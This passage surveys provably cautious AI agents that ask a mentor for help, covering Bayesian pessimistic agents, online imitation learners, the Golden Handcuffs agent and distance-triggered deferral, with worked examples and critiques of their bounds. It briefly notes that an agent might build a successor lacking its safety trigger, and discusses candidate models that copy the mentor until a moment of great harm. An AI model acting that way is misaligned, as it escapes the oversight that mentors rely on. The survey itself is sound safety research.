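A KWIK learner with noise-free answers deletes every hypothesis that an answer contradicts. This method fails when the mentor's own choices vary. For example, a single right turn contradicts neither the hypothesis that the mentor turns left 70 percent of the time nor the hypothesis that the mentor turns left 60 percent of the time. A Bayesian learner keeps both hypotheses, multiplies each one's weight by the probability of the observed turn under that hypothesis, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. If the two weights start equal, one right turn changes them to 0.43 for the 70 percent hypothesis and 0.57 for the 60 percent hypothesis. The weights before any data are the prior, and the updated weights are the posterior.

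A Bayesian agent can act alone when all the hypotheses with substantial weight agree, and ask for help when they disagree. This idea underlies the theorems that guarantee closeness to a mentor.

### Dropping implausible models

*Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag, 2013) applies the idea to the KWIK protocol. One of $K$ known models generates a sequence of symbols. At each step the learner either states a probability for every possible next symbol or says "I don't know". The run fails if the squared Hellinger distance between a stated distribution and the true one exceeds $\varepsilon$. This distance is 0 when the two distributions are identical.

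The learner gives all the models equal prior weight and predicts with their mixture, the posterior-weighted average of their predictions. It permanently drops a model once the probability that model assigned to the data falls below $\delta$ times the mixture's. The true model survives with probability at least $1-\delta$, because the ratio of the mixture's probability to the true model's is a martingale, meaning its expected next value equals its current one. The ratio starts at 1 and is never negative, so it reaches $1/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$.

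The uncertainty signal is the largest distance between the mixture and any surviving model. The learner answers when this distance is at most $\varepsilon$ and otherwise says "I don't know". Lattimore and colleagues show that, with high probability, the signal sums to at most a constant times $K\ln(K/\delta)$ over the run, so it can exceed $\varepsilon$ only about $(K/\varepsilon)\ln(K/\delta)$ times. For 100 models, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the learner could say "I don't know" up to about 76,000 times, ignoring the constant.

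This learner sees the next symbol whether or not it answered, and its answers do not affect what comes next. An agent with a mentor has neither advantage, because it sees the mentor's choice only when it asks, and its actions change the situations it will face.

### The pessimistic agent

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) presents an agent for this harder setting. The agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 after each action and tries to maximize the total, with later rewards counting less. It cannot start again after a mistake, and it may never see the same situation twice. It considers a list of world-models, each of which uses the whole history and the chosen action to assign probabilities to the next observation and reward. It also considers a list of mentor-models, which are guesses at how the mentor chooses actions. At each step it does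 the following:

1. It updates its posterior over world-models from the observations and rewards, and its posterior over mentor-models from the actions the mentor took when asked.
2. It ranks the world-models by posterior weight and takes them from the top until their combined weight exceeds a fraction $\beta$. These models form the top set.
3. For every policy, or complete plan of action, it finds the lowest value (expected discounted reward) that any model in the top set gives. It selects the policy whose lowest value is highest, and this number is the pessimistic value $Y$.
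4. It draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random, with probabilities equal to their posterior weights, and calculates the value $X$ of following that mentor-model in that world-model. It also draws a positive random number $Z$, for example uniformly between 0 and 2.
5. It queries the mentor, who then chooses the action, if $X > Y + Z$ or if $Y = 0$. Otherwise it follows its selected policy.

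Suppose a delivery robot can take the road around a frozen lake or drive across the ice. It has three world-models.

| World-model | Posterior weight | Value of the road | Value of the ice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ice holds, light traffic | 0.60 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Ice holds, heavy traffic | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Ice breaks | 0.10 | 0.6 | 0 |

With $\beta = 0.85$, the top set contains only the first two models, and the robot crosses the ice because the worst case there is 0.9. With $\beta = 0.95$, the top set contains all three models. The worst case is now 0 on the ice and 0.5 on the road, so the robot prefers the road. If the sampled mentor value is 0.8, the robot asks for help when $Z$ is below 0.3, which happens with probability 0.15. The test in step 5 compares the value the mentor might achieve with the agent's worst-case value, so unfamiliar surroundings do not by themselves cause a query.

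### Value, queries and unprecedented events

Cohen and Hutter assume that the agent gives positive prior weight to the true world-model and the mentor's true policy, and that the actual rewards never fall below some positive number. They prove that, with probability 1, the value of the agent's own policy is in the limit at least as high as the mentor's, and that the probability of a query tends to 0. Neither result includes a rate of convergence, so an agent could satisfy both and still ask at almost every step for the first billion steps. They point out that regret bounds are impossible in environments this general because of traps, situations from which no later action can recover.

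Their safety theorem covers the agent's whole life. Let $E$ be an event that has never happened, such as the robot driving onto the ice. Let $\mu_E$ be a copy of the true world-model in which the reward drops to 0 forever once $E$ happens, and let $w(\mu_E)$ be its prior weight. Then

$$P(\text{the agent never causes } E \text{ for the first time}) \;\ge\; 1-\frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)}.$$

If the mentor chooses an action that causes $E$, this does not count against the agent.

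The proof depends on the copy. Until $E$ happens, the copy and the truth make identical predictions, so the ratio of their weights stays fixed. A martingale argument like the one above shows that the weight of the truth rarely falls far below its starting value. So if $\beta$ is close enough to 1, the copy probably stays in the top set. Any plan that would cause $E$ then has a worst-case value of 0. The agent chooses a plan with a better worst case, and if there is none, $Y = 0$ and it asks the mentor.

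The designer does not need to describe $E$ or even think of it, but the list of world-models must contain the copy. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by including every model that a program can run within certain limits on time and memory. The theorem then covers every event that a program can recognize within related limits. The agent must be extremely cautious, however. If the copy has a prior weight of one in a million, a 99 percent guarantee requires $\beta = 0.99999999$.

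An agent that avoids unprecedented events can still behave differently from its mentor. In Cohen and Hutter's example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between two actions, with rewards of 1 and ½. However high $\beta$ is, the agent chooses the better action more than half the time in the long run, so an observer could eventually tell it apart from the mentor. A shopkeeper who wants more profit would welcome this, but someone who wants the agent to act like the mentor needs a different agent.

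### The imitator

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) drops the rewards. Its imitator tries to choose each action with the same probability as the mentor. The imitator keeps a posterior over candidate policies for the mentor and updates it only when the mentor acts. Candidates are ranked by posterior weight, and one belongs to the top set if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of itself and all the candidates ranked above it. A smaller $\alpha$ admits more candidates.

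The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any candidate in the top set gives it. These minimum probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability of a query:

$$\theta_t = 1-\sum_a \min_{\pi \in \text{top set}} \pi(a \mid \text{history}).$$

Here is an example with three candidates.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Candidate 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
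| Candidate 3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Minimum | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The agent turns left on its own with probability 0.2, right with probability 0.3, and asks with probability 0.5. If candidate 3 loses enough weight to leave the top set, the minimums become 0.6 and 0.3, and the query probability falls to 0.1. If all three candidates give left 0.7 and right 0.3, the query probability is 0, however novel the input. It is also 0 if they all predict an even split, because the agent can copy a random mentor by choosing at random.

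Because the agent takes minimums, it never takes an action by itself with a higher probability than the mentor would, as long as the mentor's true policy is in the top set. When queries are counted too, the probability of each action is at most $1+\theta_t$ times the mentor's, so an action that the mentor would never take has probability 0. If candidate 3 is the true policy, for example, the agent turns left with a total probability of $0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.3$, compared with the mentor's 0.2.

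Cohen and colleagues prove that the true policy, with prior weight $w$, stays in the top set forever with probability at least $1-\alpha/w$. They also bound the query probabilities. If there are $|A|$ possible actions,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\theta_t^3\right]\;\le\;\frac{|A|}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right).$$

This bound makes queries rarer over time but does not limit their total number. Suppose the query probability at step $t$ is $1/\sqrt t$. The cubes of these probabilities add up to about 2.6 over an infinite run, but the agent asks about 2,000 times in the first million steps and 20,000 in the first hundred million. In general, if the right-hand side of the bound is $S$, the expected number of queries in $T$ steps is at most $S^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. KWIK, by contrast, limits the total number of queries however long the run is.

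### A toy run and its bound

Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator on an imaginary travel agency with three clients. At each step, the first client wants a restaurant with probability 1/4, the second and third with probability 1/16 each, and otherwise there is nothing to do. The mentor replies with four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. For each client, each feature is a "yes" with a fixed probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Four features for each of three clients, with three possible probabilities each, give $3^{12} = 531{,}441$ candidate policies. A client leaves once the recommendations are clearly wrong for them.

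With $\alpha = 10^{-14}$, the imitator made an average of 487 queries in 32,768 steps over 20 runs, and no client left. About 12,300 of those steps included a request, so the imitator handled roughly 96 percent of requests alone.

The theorem predicts nothing of the kind. With 17 possible actions (sixteen combinations of features and doing nothing) and equal prior weights, the bound is

$$17 \times 10^{42} \times (24 \times 531{,}441 + 12) \approx 2 \times 10^{50}.$$

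No probability exceeds 1, so the sum of cubes over 32,768 steps is at most 32,768 even without the theorem. The theorem rules out querying at every step only for runs longer than about $2 \times 10^{50}$ steps. A larger $\alpha$ would lower the bound, but $\alpha$ has to stay below $w$, or there is no longer any guarantee that the top set keeps the truth. Even as $\alpha$ approaches $w$, the bound is about $3 \times 10^{25}$. Cohen and colleagues call the cubic dependence on $\alpha$ unfortunate and do not know whether a better proof could improve it.

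Their theorem about rare events has the same weakness. Under the theorem, an event that is unlikely enough when the mentor acts throughout is also unlikely when the imitator acts, provided that the environment does not react to who chose the action. With the toy run's settings, this bound falls below 1 only for events whose probability under the mentor is below about $e^{-6\times 10^{19}}$. The low number of queries and the satisfied clients are therefore experimental results on a problem whose true policy was on the list. The theorem shows that the method eventually works but gives no time by which it will.

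The toy run also shows that the imitator keeps asking because candidates in its top set still disagree. Only four distinct observations occur, so none stays novel for long. In one run, the posterior weights after 1,000 steps imply that the mentor had already answered 44 requests from the second client, but candidates in the top set still gave one recommendation probabilities ranging from 0.11 to 0.44. The true probability was 0.22, and the agent made that recommendation by itself with half that probability, 0.11. With $\alpha = 10^{-14}$, it takes about 80 "yes" answers in a row to separate a feature with probability 1 from one with probability 2/3.

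### The 2026 agent

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, returned to rewards and replaced the worst case with a simpler device, a prior that allows for rewards as low as $-L$, where $L$ is large, although the true rewards are between 0 and 1. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from an untested plan and a lot to lose. This makes it cautious, which is the effect the title calls "golden handcuffs".

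The agent has one or more mentors and two triggers for handing over control. The safety trigger lets a mentor act for one step whenever the highest value the agent expects from any plan is $-1$ or lower. With $L = 999$, a probability of 0.2 percent that every future reward will be $-999$ is enough to fire this trigger, since the expected value is then at most $1 - 1000 \times 0.002 = -1$. The other trigger fires at random, with probability $t^{-1/3}$ at step $t$, and lets a mentor act for a stretch of steps so that the agent learns strategies it would never risk trying by itself.

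The safety trigger has a limit on its total number of queries, which the imitator lacks. The expected number over an infinite run is at most

$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\ln\frac1{w},$$

where $w$ is the prior weight of the true world-model and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, by which the agent multiplies the importance of rewards for each step of delay. For $L = 999$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $w = 2^{-100}$, this is about 690,000. The dependence on $w$ is only logarithmic, so a truth that starts with a tiny weight costs far less than it does in the imitator's bound. The random trigger has no such limit. In the same example, it may give the mentors about 345,000 of the first million steps, or 35 percent, but only about 5 percent of the first billion.

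Ebtekar and Cohen also prove a rate for performance, which the 2020 agent lacked. For any small $\epsilon > 0$, the agent's value is more than $\epsilon$ below the best mentor's at no more than roughly $T^{2/3+\epsilon}$ of the first $T$ steps. This comparison excludes mentors that the random trigger almost never selects.

Their safety theorem uses a precise definition of novelty. The stopping complexity of a moment is the length of the shortest program that reads the history as it unfolds and halts at exactly that moment. If a short program can recognize an event $E$, then a slightly longer one can halt at its first occurrence. The agent's prior includes worlds in which every reward after that point is $-L$, much like the copy $\mu_E$ in the 2020 proof. If $K(E)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognizes $E$, and

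$$L \ge 2^{K(E)+C}$$

for a certain constant $C$, the agent never causes $E$ until a mentor has done so. Each extra bit doubles the required $L$ and therefore also doubles the limit on safety queries. If $K(E)+C$ is 50, the limit in the example rises from 690,000 to about $8 \times 10^{17}$.

Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge further drawbacks. The agent cannot distinguish good novelty from bad, so it also avoids harmless achievements that are beyond its mentors. It might also build a successor without the safety trigger, which a mentor could be unable to stop.

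### Objections about computation and the weight of the truth

None of these agents is practical for a rich set of models. Cohen and Hutter's algorithm for an approximately optimal version of their agent considers every possible future up to a planning horizon. With two actions, two observations, two rewards, a discount factor of 0.99 and a tolerance of 0.01, the horizon is 459 steps and there are about $10^{414}$ futures. Cohen and Hutter say they aimed to solve a problem that would be hard even with unlimited computing power, and that better methods for approximate Bayesian reasoning would make their agent more practical. The Golden Handcuffs agent is not computable, because its prior covers all programs, including those that never finish.

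Michael Cohen presented the imitator to other AI safety researchers in a forum post (michaelcohen (2021), in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*). Paul Christiano replied with a case in which $N$ candidates have equal weight and the agent can do no better than ask on all $N$ decisions, so queries grow in proportion to $1/w$. If a model of a person takes a trillion bits to write down, and the prior halves the weight for each bit, $1/w$ is about $2^{10^{12}}$. Cohen agreed that no better dependence on $w$ was possible in this case and that his own bound was worse. But he found the case far-fetched because it requires wrong candidates to err one at a time. He argued that in practice each early answer would rule out a large share of them, and the weight of the truth would grow exponentially.

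The candidates that remain after this phase are worrying because they predict the mentor correctly until some moment when an error would do great harm. Vanessa Kosoy suggested a rule that assumes two possible actions and deterministic candidates. Suppose the harmful candidates have a total prior weight of at most $\epsilon$, and the truth has at least $\delta$. The agent adds up the weights of the surviving candidates that predict each action and asks only if the totals differ by no more than $\epsilon$ and neither is zero. This takes on the order of $\log(1/\epsilon)+\epsilon/\delta$ queries. For $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.001$, that is fewer than 20, instead of about 1,000. Christiano accepted the argument for deterministic mentors but thought that $\epsilon/\delta$ could well be $2^{100}$ or more. He also noted that running many candidates side by side would multiply the computation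 needed for every decision.

Modern training produces one network, with no ranked list of alternatives. Kosoy proposed training several networks from different random starting points and asking for help when they disagree, or measuring confidence with a Gaussian process that approximates a wide neural network. She added that neither would come with a formal guarantee. Evan Hubinger objected that networks from the same training process tend to make the same errors, so they may agree when they are all wrong. The ensemble in the $\sin(x^2+y^2)$ experiment somewhat supports this worry, since its disagreement was a poor guide to which inputs were determined.

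All the theorems also require the truth to be among the candidates. Cohen and Hutter call this assumption innocuous if the list contains every world-model that a program can approximate. The forum post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, adds that an imitator has to model only the mentor and can be larger than the mentor. But Cohen and colleagues concede in their 2022 paper that a computational model will always differ somewhat from a real mentor. They leave open what happens when the best candidate is only approximately right.

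*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026), a more recent defence of priors over all programs, avoids this assumption for prediction. It proves a bound that holds for any data, even data chosen by an adversary. Up to a constant, its predictor's total loss exceeds a rival's by no more than the information about the data that the rival's code contains and the predictor lacks. The predictor is not computable, but the paper reviews preliminary evidence that large neural networks roughly approximate it. This makes it more plausible that a network can predict well without a handpicked list of hypotheses. It does not provide a deferral rule, because which alternatives are still plausible, and whether they disagree about the next action, cannot be inferred from a single network's low total loss.

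### Density as a stand-in

The Bayesian guarantees require a prior that gives weight to the true model, a top set or mixture of models that retains it, and a signal that responds to disagreement about actions or values. An easily computed signal that could replace all of this would be valuable.

A density score cannot supply weight on the truth, because it describes the inputs and not the mentor. If someone swapped the labels "edible" and "poisonous" on every training photograph and left the feature map unchanged, every correct answer would be reversed, but the DDU density of each photograph would stay the same. A density threshold also cannot replace a top set, because it rejects inputs, whereas a top set rejects candidate policies, and the imitator's failure probability of $\alpha/w$ refers to those candidates.

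As under KWIK, plausible candidates can disagree on an input in a dense region and agree on one in a sparse region. The travel agency's second client is a familiar input on which they still disagree. The robot at the lake may have passed the lake every day, so that its camera images are in a dense region, yet nobody has ever driven on the ice. A density over observations cannot detect that an action is untested. The density would have to cover the observation and the action together, and even then it would not reflect how much reward is at stake.

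The Golden Handcuffs agent responds to yet another kind of novelty. A short program can count to $2^{40}$ and stop, so if $L$ is large enough, the agent hands step $2^{40}$ to a mentor even if the input is ordinary. A frame of random static has a low density under almost any model of natural images, but there may be no short program that singles it out.

A designer can still add a density trigger to the imitator's own rule. The mentor chooses the action on the extra queries, so the agent's behaviour stays as close to the mentor's as before, but the bound on query probabilities no longer applies.

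There is one case in which density measures disagreement exactly. Suppose the feature map is fixed, the mentor's answer is a linear function of the features plus Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and the prior over linear functions is flat. After $n$ answers, the posterior variance of the prediction at $z$ is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big(1+M(z)^2\big), \qquad M(z)^2=(z-\bar z)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\bar z),$$

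where $\bar z$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the features of the inputs that the mentor has answered. The log density of a single Gaussian with the same mean and covariance is a constant minus $M(z)^2/2$. The two signals therefore rank inputs in exactly opposite order, with the lowest density where plausible linear functions disagree most. Kosoy's Gaussian process is similar, since its variance depends on the positions of the answered inputs and not on the answers, as long as its settings stay fixed.

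Even here the density omits the factor $1/n$, just as it did not reflect the number of observations in the coin example. DDU also fits a separate Gaussian to each class, so its density can rank inputs differently from the disagreement among plausible linear functions. In the mushroom example, the photograph halfway in probability between the two species has a lower DDU density than the typical edible one. But plausible linear functions disagree less about it, because its $M^2$ under a single Gaussian is 0.09, compared with 0.78 for the typical one.

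## Asking for help far from earlier answers, for a promise about irreversible errors

The Bayesian agents need a list of candidate models and a posterior over it, which is infeasible for most real problems. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) designed an agent that asks when the current input is far from the inputs the mentor has already dealt with. Of the agents with guarantees, this one is the most similar to a density trigger, which also asks when an input is far from the data.

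In each of $T$ rounds, the agent sees an input $x_t$ and either takes an action $y_t$ or queries the mentor and takes the mentor's action. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$ is the probability of getting through the round without a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. A catastrophe is any irreparable error, such as a crash or a serious medical mistake. The product of the payoffs is the chance of surviving the whole run, and the regret is the mentor's chance minus the agent's:

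$$R_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t\big(x_t,\pi^m(x_t)\big)-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t),$$

where $\pi^m(x)$ is the action the mentor takes at $x$.

The chances of surviving each round multiply, so an agent with a payoff of 0.99 in every round survives 100 rounds with probability 0.37. Most theorems about online learning guarantee only that the average regret per round shrinks, which would still let such small risks accumulate. Plaut and colleagues require the total regret to approach 0 as the run gets longer, while the number of queries grows more slowly than the run's length.

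The agent never observes a payoff, because in real life one can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. It learns only the mentor's action, and only when it asks. The guarantee is also relative to the mentor, so if the mentor would cause a catastrophe in 30 percent of runs, the agent may too. Plaut and colleagues think that high-stakes applications need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid an application if no such mentor exists.

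### Local generalization

An agent that asks only sometimes must reuse old answers in new places. The assumption that permits this is local generalization. There is a number $L$ such that, for all inputs $x$ and $x'$ and every round $t$,

$$\big|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\big|\;\le\;L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert .$$

Both payoffs are for input $x$, the first from the mentor's action for $x$ and the second from the action the mentor took at $x'$. Suppose the delivery robot at the frozen lake measures ice thickness in centimetres, and $L$ is 0.01. If the mentor crossed at 30 cm, then crossing at 29 cm is at most one percentage point more dangerous than whatever the mentor would do at 29 cm. The assumption gives no information about actions the mentor has never taken nearby.

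When the mentor is optimal, local generalization follows from the more familiar condition that the payoff of each fixed action changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. Taking the mentor's action for $x'$ at $x$ instead lowers its payoff by at most $L\lVert x-x'\rVert$. At $x'$, that action is at least as good as the mentor's action for $x$, whose payoff at $x'$ is at most $L\lVert x-x'\rVert$ below its payoff at $x$. These two losses add up to at most $2L\lVert x-x'\rVert$, so local generalization holds with the constant $2L$.

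Plaut and colleagues also show that some such assumption is necessary. If the payoff is 1 for the mentor's action and 0 for every other action, one error ends the run, so the agent must make none, as under KWIK. They prove that this is impossible with few queries, even when the mentor's policy comes from a simple class and no input is much more likely than any other.

### Many sections, few queries

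Local generalization alone is not enough either. Plaut and colleagues prove that for any agent whose number of queries grows more slowly than the length of the run, the worst-case regret approaches 1, so there are problems in which the agent almost certainly fails even though the mentor never does. This holds even if the agent knows $L$ and all the inputs in advance, and even if the inputs are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1.

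The construction divides the interval from 0 to 1 into $f$ equal sections. In each section, a coin flip decides which of two actions is right. The right action's payoff is 1 everywhere. The wrong action's payoff is 1 at the edges of the section and falls linearly to $1-L/(2f)$ in the middle. Because both actions are equally good at the edges, the right action can change from one section to the next without violating local generalization, so a query in one section gives no information about which action is right in any other.

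The proof sets the number of sections to roughly the square root of the product of the number of queries and the number of rounds. With too few sections, the agent could ask once in each. With as many sections as rounds, each error would do so little harm that an agent that is always wrong would still survive with probability at least about $e^{-L/2}$, which is 0.61 for $L=1$.

For example, take a million rounds, 1,000 queries and $L=1$. This gives about 31,600 sections, and at most 1,000 of them contain a query. In the others the agent has to guess, so it is wrong in about 484,000 rounds. An error is fatal with probability $1/(4f)$ on average, or about 8 in a million. These probabilities add up to about 3.8, so the agent survives with probability about $e^{-3.8}$, or 2 percent.

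No uncertainty signal can prevent this, since nothing the agent has observed bears on the right action in a section without a query. The designer has to limit how complicated the mentor's policy can be. In the construction, any combination of right actions is possible, so the VC dimension of the set of policies grows with the number of sections. The positive results assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class $\Pi$ with a finite VC dimension $d$, which is another case of realizability. They also limit the adversary to choosing a distribution for each input, which may make no region more than $1/\sigma$ times as likely as a fixed baseline does. If the adversary can choose the inputs directly, $\Pi$ must have a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter condition that even simple cut-offs violate.

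### The algorithm line by line

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, give a more general algorithm. It combines a default learner, which would do well if no error were catastrophic, with a distance check. The version for two actions works as follows:

1. Before the run, the agent replaces $\Pi$ with a finite list of policies that approximates it and gives each policy the same weight. It also creates an empty store $X$ for answered states.
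2. In each round it observes the state $s_t$ and draws a proposed action. The probability of an action is the combined weight of the policies that choose it.
3. It finds the nearest state in $X$ at which the mentor took the proposed action. If there is none, the distance counts as infinite.
4. If this distance is greater than $\varepsilon$, the agent queries the mentor, takes the mentor's action, and adds the state and the answer to $X$.
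5. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.
6. In every round, it also decides at random, with probability $k/T$, to use the mentor's answer for training, and asks for it if it has not already done so. It multiplies the weight of each policy that disagrees with the answer by $1/e$, or about 0.37, and rescales the weights.

Only the queries in step 4 add to the store. When the agent makes a random query in a familiar state, it still takes its own proposed action that round and uses the answer only to train the default learner.

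Suppose the robot's store contains two answers, "cross" at 30 cm and "take the road" at 8 cm, and $\varepsilon$ is 2 cm. At 29 cm the default learner proposes crossing. The nearest "cross" answer is 1 cm away, so the robot crosses. At 9 cm the learner proposes crossing again, this time wrongly. The nearest answer of any kind is 1 cm away, but the nearest "cross" answer is 21 cm away, so the robot asks. If the learner had proposed the road at 9 cm, the robot would have taken it without asking.

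### Why errors are cheap and queries run out

Call a round an error if the proposed action differs from the mentor's. When there is no error, the agent takes the mentor's action whether it asks or not, and loses nothing. When there is an error and the distance is greater than $\varepsilon$, the agent asks and again loses nothing. The remaining case is an error with a stored state $s'$ within $\varepsilon$, at which the mentor took the very action that the agent is about to take. By local generalization, this action costs at most $L\varepsilon$ compared with the mentor's. Therefore

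$$\text{regret}\;\le\;L\cdot\varepsilon\cdot\mathbb{E}[\text{number of errors}].$$

With $L=0.01$ per centimetre, $\varepsilon=2$ cm and five expected errors, the robot's chance of a catastrophe is at most 10 percentage points higher than the mentor's. The agent never uses payoffs to choose actions, so the bound holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization at the same time. The designer therefore does not need to list the possible catastrophes.

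The random queries keep the number of errors small. If the default learner saw the mentor's answer in every round, it would make on the order of $d\log T+1/\sigma$ errors. Seeing only a random fraction $k/T$ of the answers multiplies the bound by at most $T/k$. For example, a learner that makes at most 30 errors with full feedback would make at most about 300 if it saw one answer in ten.

Distance-triggered queries are limited because the space fills up. Some of them happen when the proposal was wrong, and there are no more of these than errors. Consider the others, for one action at a time. If two of these states were within $\varepsilon$ of each other, the answer at the first would have made the query at the second unnecessary, so they must all be more than $\varepsilon$ apart. On a 40 cm range of ice thickness with $\varepsilon=2$ cm, there is room for at most 20 such states per action.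 In general,

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{queries}]\;\le\;k+\mathbb{E}[\text{errors}]+C_n\,|A|\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[D^n]}{\varepsilon^n},$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions, $n$ the number of features, $D$ the largest distance between two states in the run, and $C_n$ a constant that depends on $n$. (The formula leaves out a small term for runs in which $D$ is less than $\varepsilon$.)

### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

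The 2025 paper extends the result to an agent that must earn rewards in a world where its actions affect what happens next and it can never start again. It uses a problem called "Heaven or Hell" to show why help is necessary. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and an agent without help cannot tell which action is the good one.

Whether regret reflects an irreversible error depends on how regret is defined. The value theorem for Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent compares the agent with a mentor who takes over from the agent's current situation. By that standard, a robot at the bottom of the lake is doing as well as any mentor could from there. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the agent's total reward with that of a mentor who starts from the same initial state and acts separately, so the sunken robot has large regret.

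The proof splits this regret into two parts. The first comes from the agent's own actions in the states it reaches, and is at most the number of errors, because no reward exceeds 1. The second comes from being in worse states than the mentor would be in. To bound this part, local generalization has to apply to transitions, meaning that copying the mentor's action from a nearby state changes the probabilities of the next state by at most $L$ times the distance. The proof treats a move away from the mentor's path as a kind of catastrophe. If the regret for avoiding catastrophe is at most $r$, the agent's distribution over states is never more than $r$ away from the mentor's, and over $T$ rounds this adds at most $Tr$ to the regret. With $r=0.001$, 300 errors and a million rounds, the total regret is at most 1,300.

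Traps make regret bounds impossible in environments as general as Cohen and Hutter's, but a bound can be proved when a mentor, local generalization and a limited class of policies are assumed together. Plaut and colleagues believe their bound is the first such guarantee for environments with infinitely many states, where an agent may never see the same state twice.

### The cost of many features

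A smaller $\varepsilon$ makes errors cheaper but leaves room for more queries. Plaut and colleagues balance the two with $\varepsilon=T^{-1/(n+1)}$ and $k=T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. The regret for avoiding catastrophe and the fraction of rounds with a query are then both proportional to

$$T^{-1/(2n+2)},$$

apart from other factors. The table shows what this means for a run of a million rounds. Its last column gives the length of run at which the factor falls to 0.1.

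| Features $n$ | Threshold $\varepsilon$ | Factor $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$ | Rounds needed for 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.010 | 0.100 | $10^{6}$ |
| 10 | 0.285 | 0.534 | $10^{22}$ |
| 100 | 0.872 | 0.934 | $10^{202}$ |
| 512 | 0.973 | 0.987 | $10^{1026}$ |

With two features, the agent asks for help in about a tenth of the rounds. With 512 features, a typical number for a neural network, random training queries alone take up 987,000 of the million rounds, so the agent still depends heavily on help even though the theorem holds.

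The omitted factors weaken the bounds further. The regret bound contains $L$ and $d\log T+1/\sigma$. With two features, $L=1$ and $d=10$, the product of $T^{-1/6}$ and $d\ln T$ falls below 1 only after about $10^{15}$ rounds. For a linear classifier on 512 features, the VC dimension $d$ is 513. The query bound contains $D^n$, which is about $10^{154}$ for $D=2$ and $n=512$.

Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are barely sublinear when $n$ is large and that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. They suggest giving the agent an initial dataset so that it does not have to cover the whole space with queries. The proof also leaves some room for improvement, because it counts separated states only among those the agent visits. If the visited states lie close to a low-dimensional surface, far fewer of them can be separated. To benefit from this, the designer would have to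 show that the features have this structure and then choose $\varepsilon$ and $k$ accordingly.

The approach gives usable numbers in one dimension, where the 2024 paper has a separate algorithm for policies that change their action only a few times along a line, like the mushroom cut-off that KWIK could not handle. The agent divides the line into short buckets, asks once in each bucket it enters, and reuses that answer for later inputs there. When a bucket has received a certain number of inputs, the agent splits it in half and asks in the half that has no answer yet. The agent can err only in a bucket that contains the cut-off, and the loss there is at most $L$ times the bucket's length.

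If the inputs lie between 0 and 1 and the agent starts with buckets of length $1/g$, it makes at most $5g$ queries, and for a single cut-off its regret is at most $4LT/g^2$. With a million inputs and $g=31{,}623$, that is at most about 158,000 queries and a regret of $0.004L$. The bound holds even if an adversary chooses every input. The agent can still make errors near the cut-off, which KWIK forbids, but together they add very little regret.

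### How much to ask of a distance oracle

For step 3, the algorithm needs an oracle that returns the distance to the nearest relevant answer. Plaut and colleagues argue that this is a modest demand, because the states can be any encoding of the agent's situation and the agent needs to know neither the encoding nor $L$. They consider such an oracle far from trivial, but easier to build than a suitable encoding.

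In the paper's example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, local generalization could fail for an encoding that records only the size, but a better encoding would place the two spots far apart.

In this example, however, the oracle can return the right distance only if it reflects the jump in risk at 3 mm, which is the kind of thing the agent was supposed to learn from the mentor. Requiring only that a suitable encoding exists is also a weak condition. An encoding that places all states at least 1 apart satisfies local generalization with $L=1$, because payoffs never differ by more than 1. But with $\varepsilon$ below 1, the agent would then ask in every new state. Similarly, multiplying all distances by 10 divides $L$ by 10 but can multiply the number of separated states by $10^n$. A useful encoding has to place states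 with similar consequences close together as well as keep states with different consequences apart.

Plaut and colleagues are more cautious in their conclusion, where they list the reliance on perfectly computed distances as a limitation. They compare it to requiring a perfect novelty detector, which they call a major open problem. (A later section covers impossibility results for novelty detection.) They hope for a version of the theorem with a more realistic detector, which a designer with a density score would need.

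### What a density score needs to replace the distance

In 2024, Plaut and colleagues suggested that the score of a novelty detector could stand in for the distance. Their proof shows what such a score must satisfy. Suppose the agent takes a proposed action $a$ by itself whenever a density score $q_a(s)$ is at least $\tau$. The regret bound still holds if

$$q_a(s)\ge\tau\;\Longrightarrow\;\text{some answered state } s' \text{ has } \pi^m(s')=a \text{ and } \lVert s-s'\rVert\le\varepsilon,$$

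with distances measured in features for which local generalization holds. So high density must imply that there is a nearby answer recommending the same action. The query bound needs something in the other direction. Once the mentor has recommended $a$ at $s$, the score $q_a$ must be at least $\tau$ everywhere within some fixed radius of $s$, or the agent will keep asking about the same place. This requires an update after every query.

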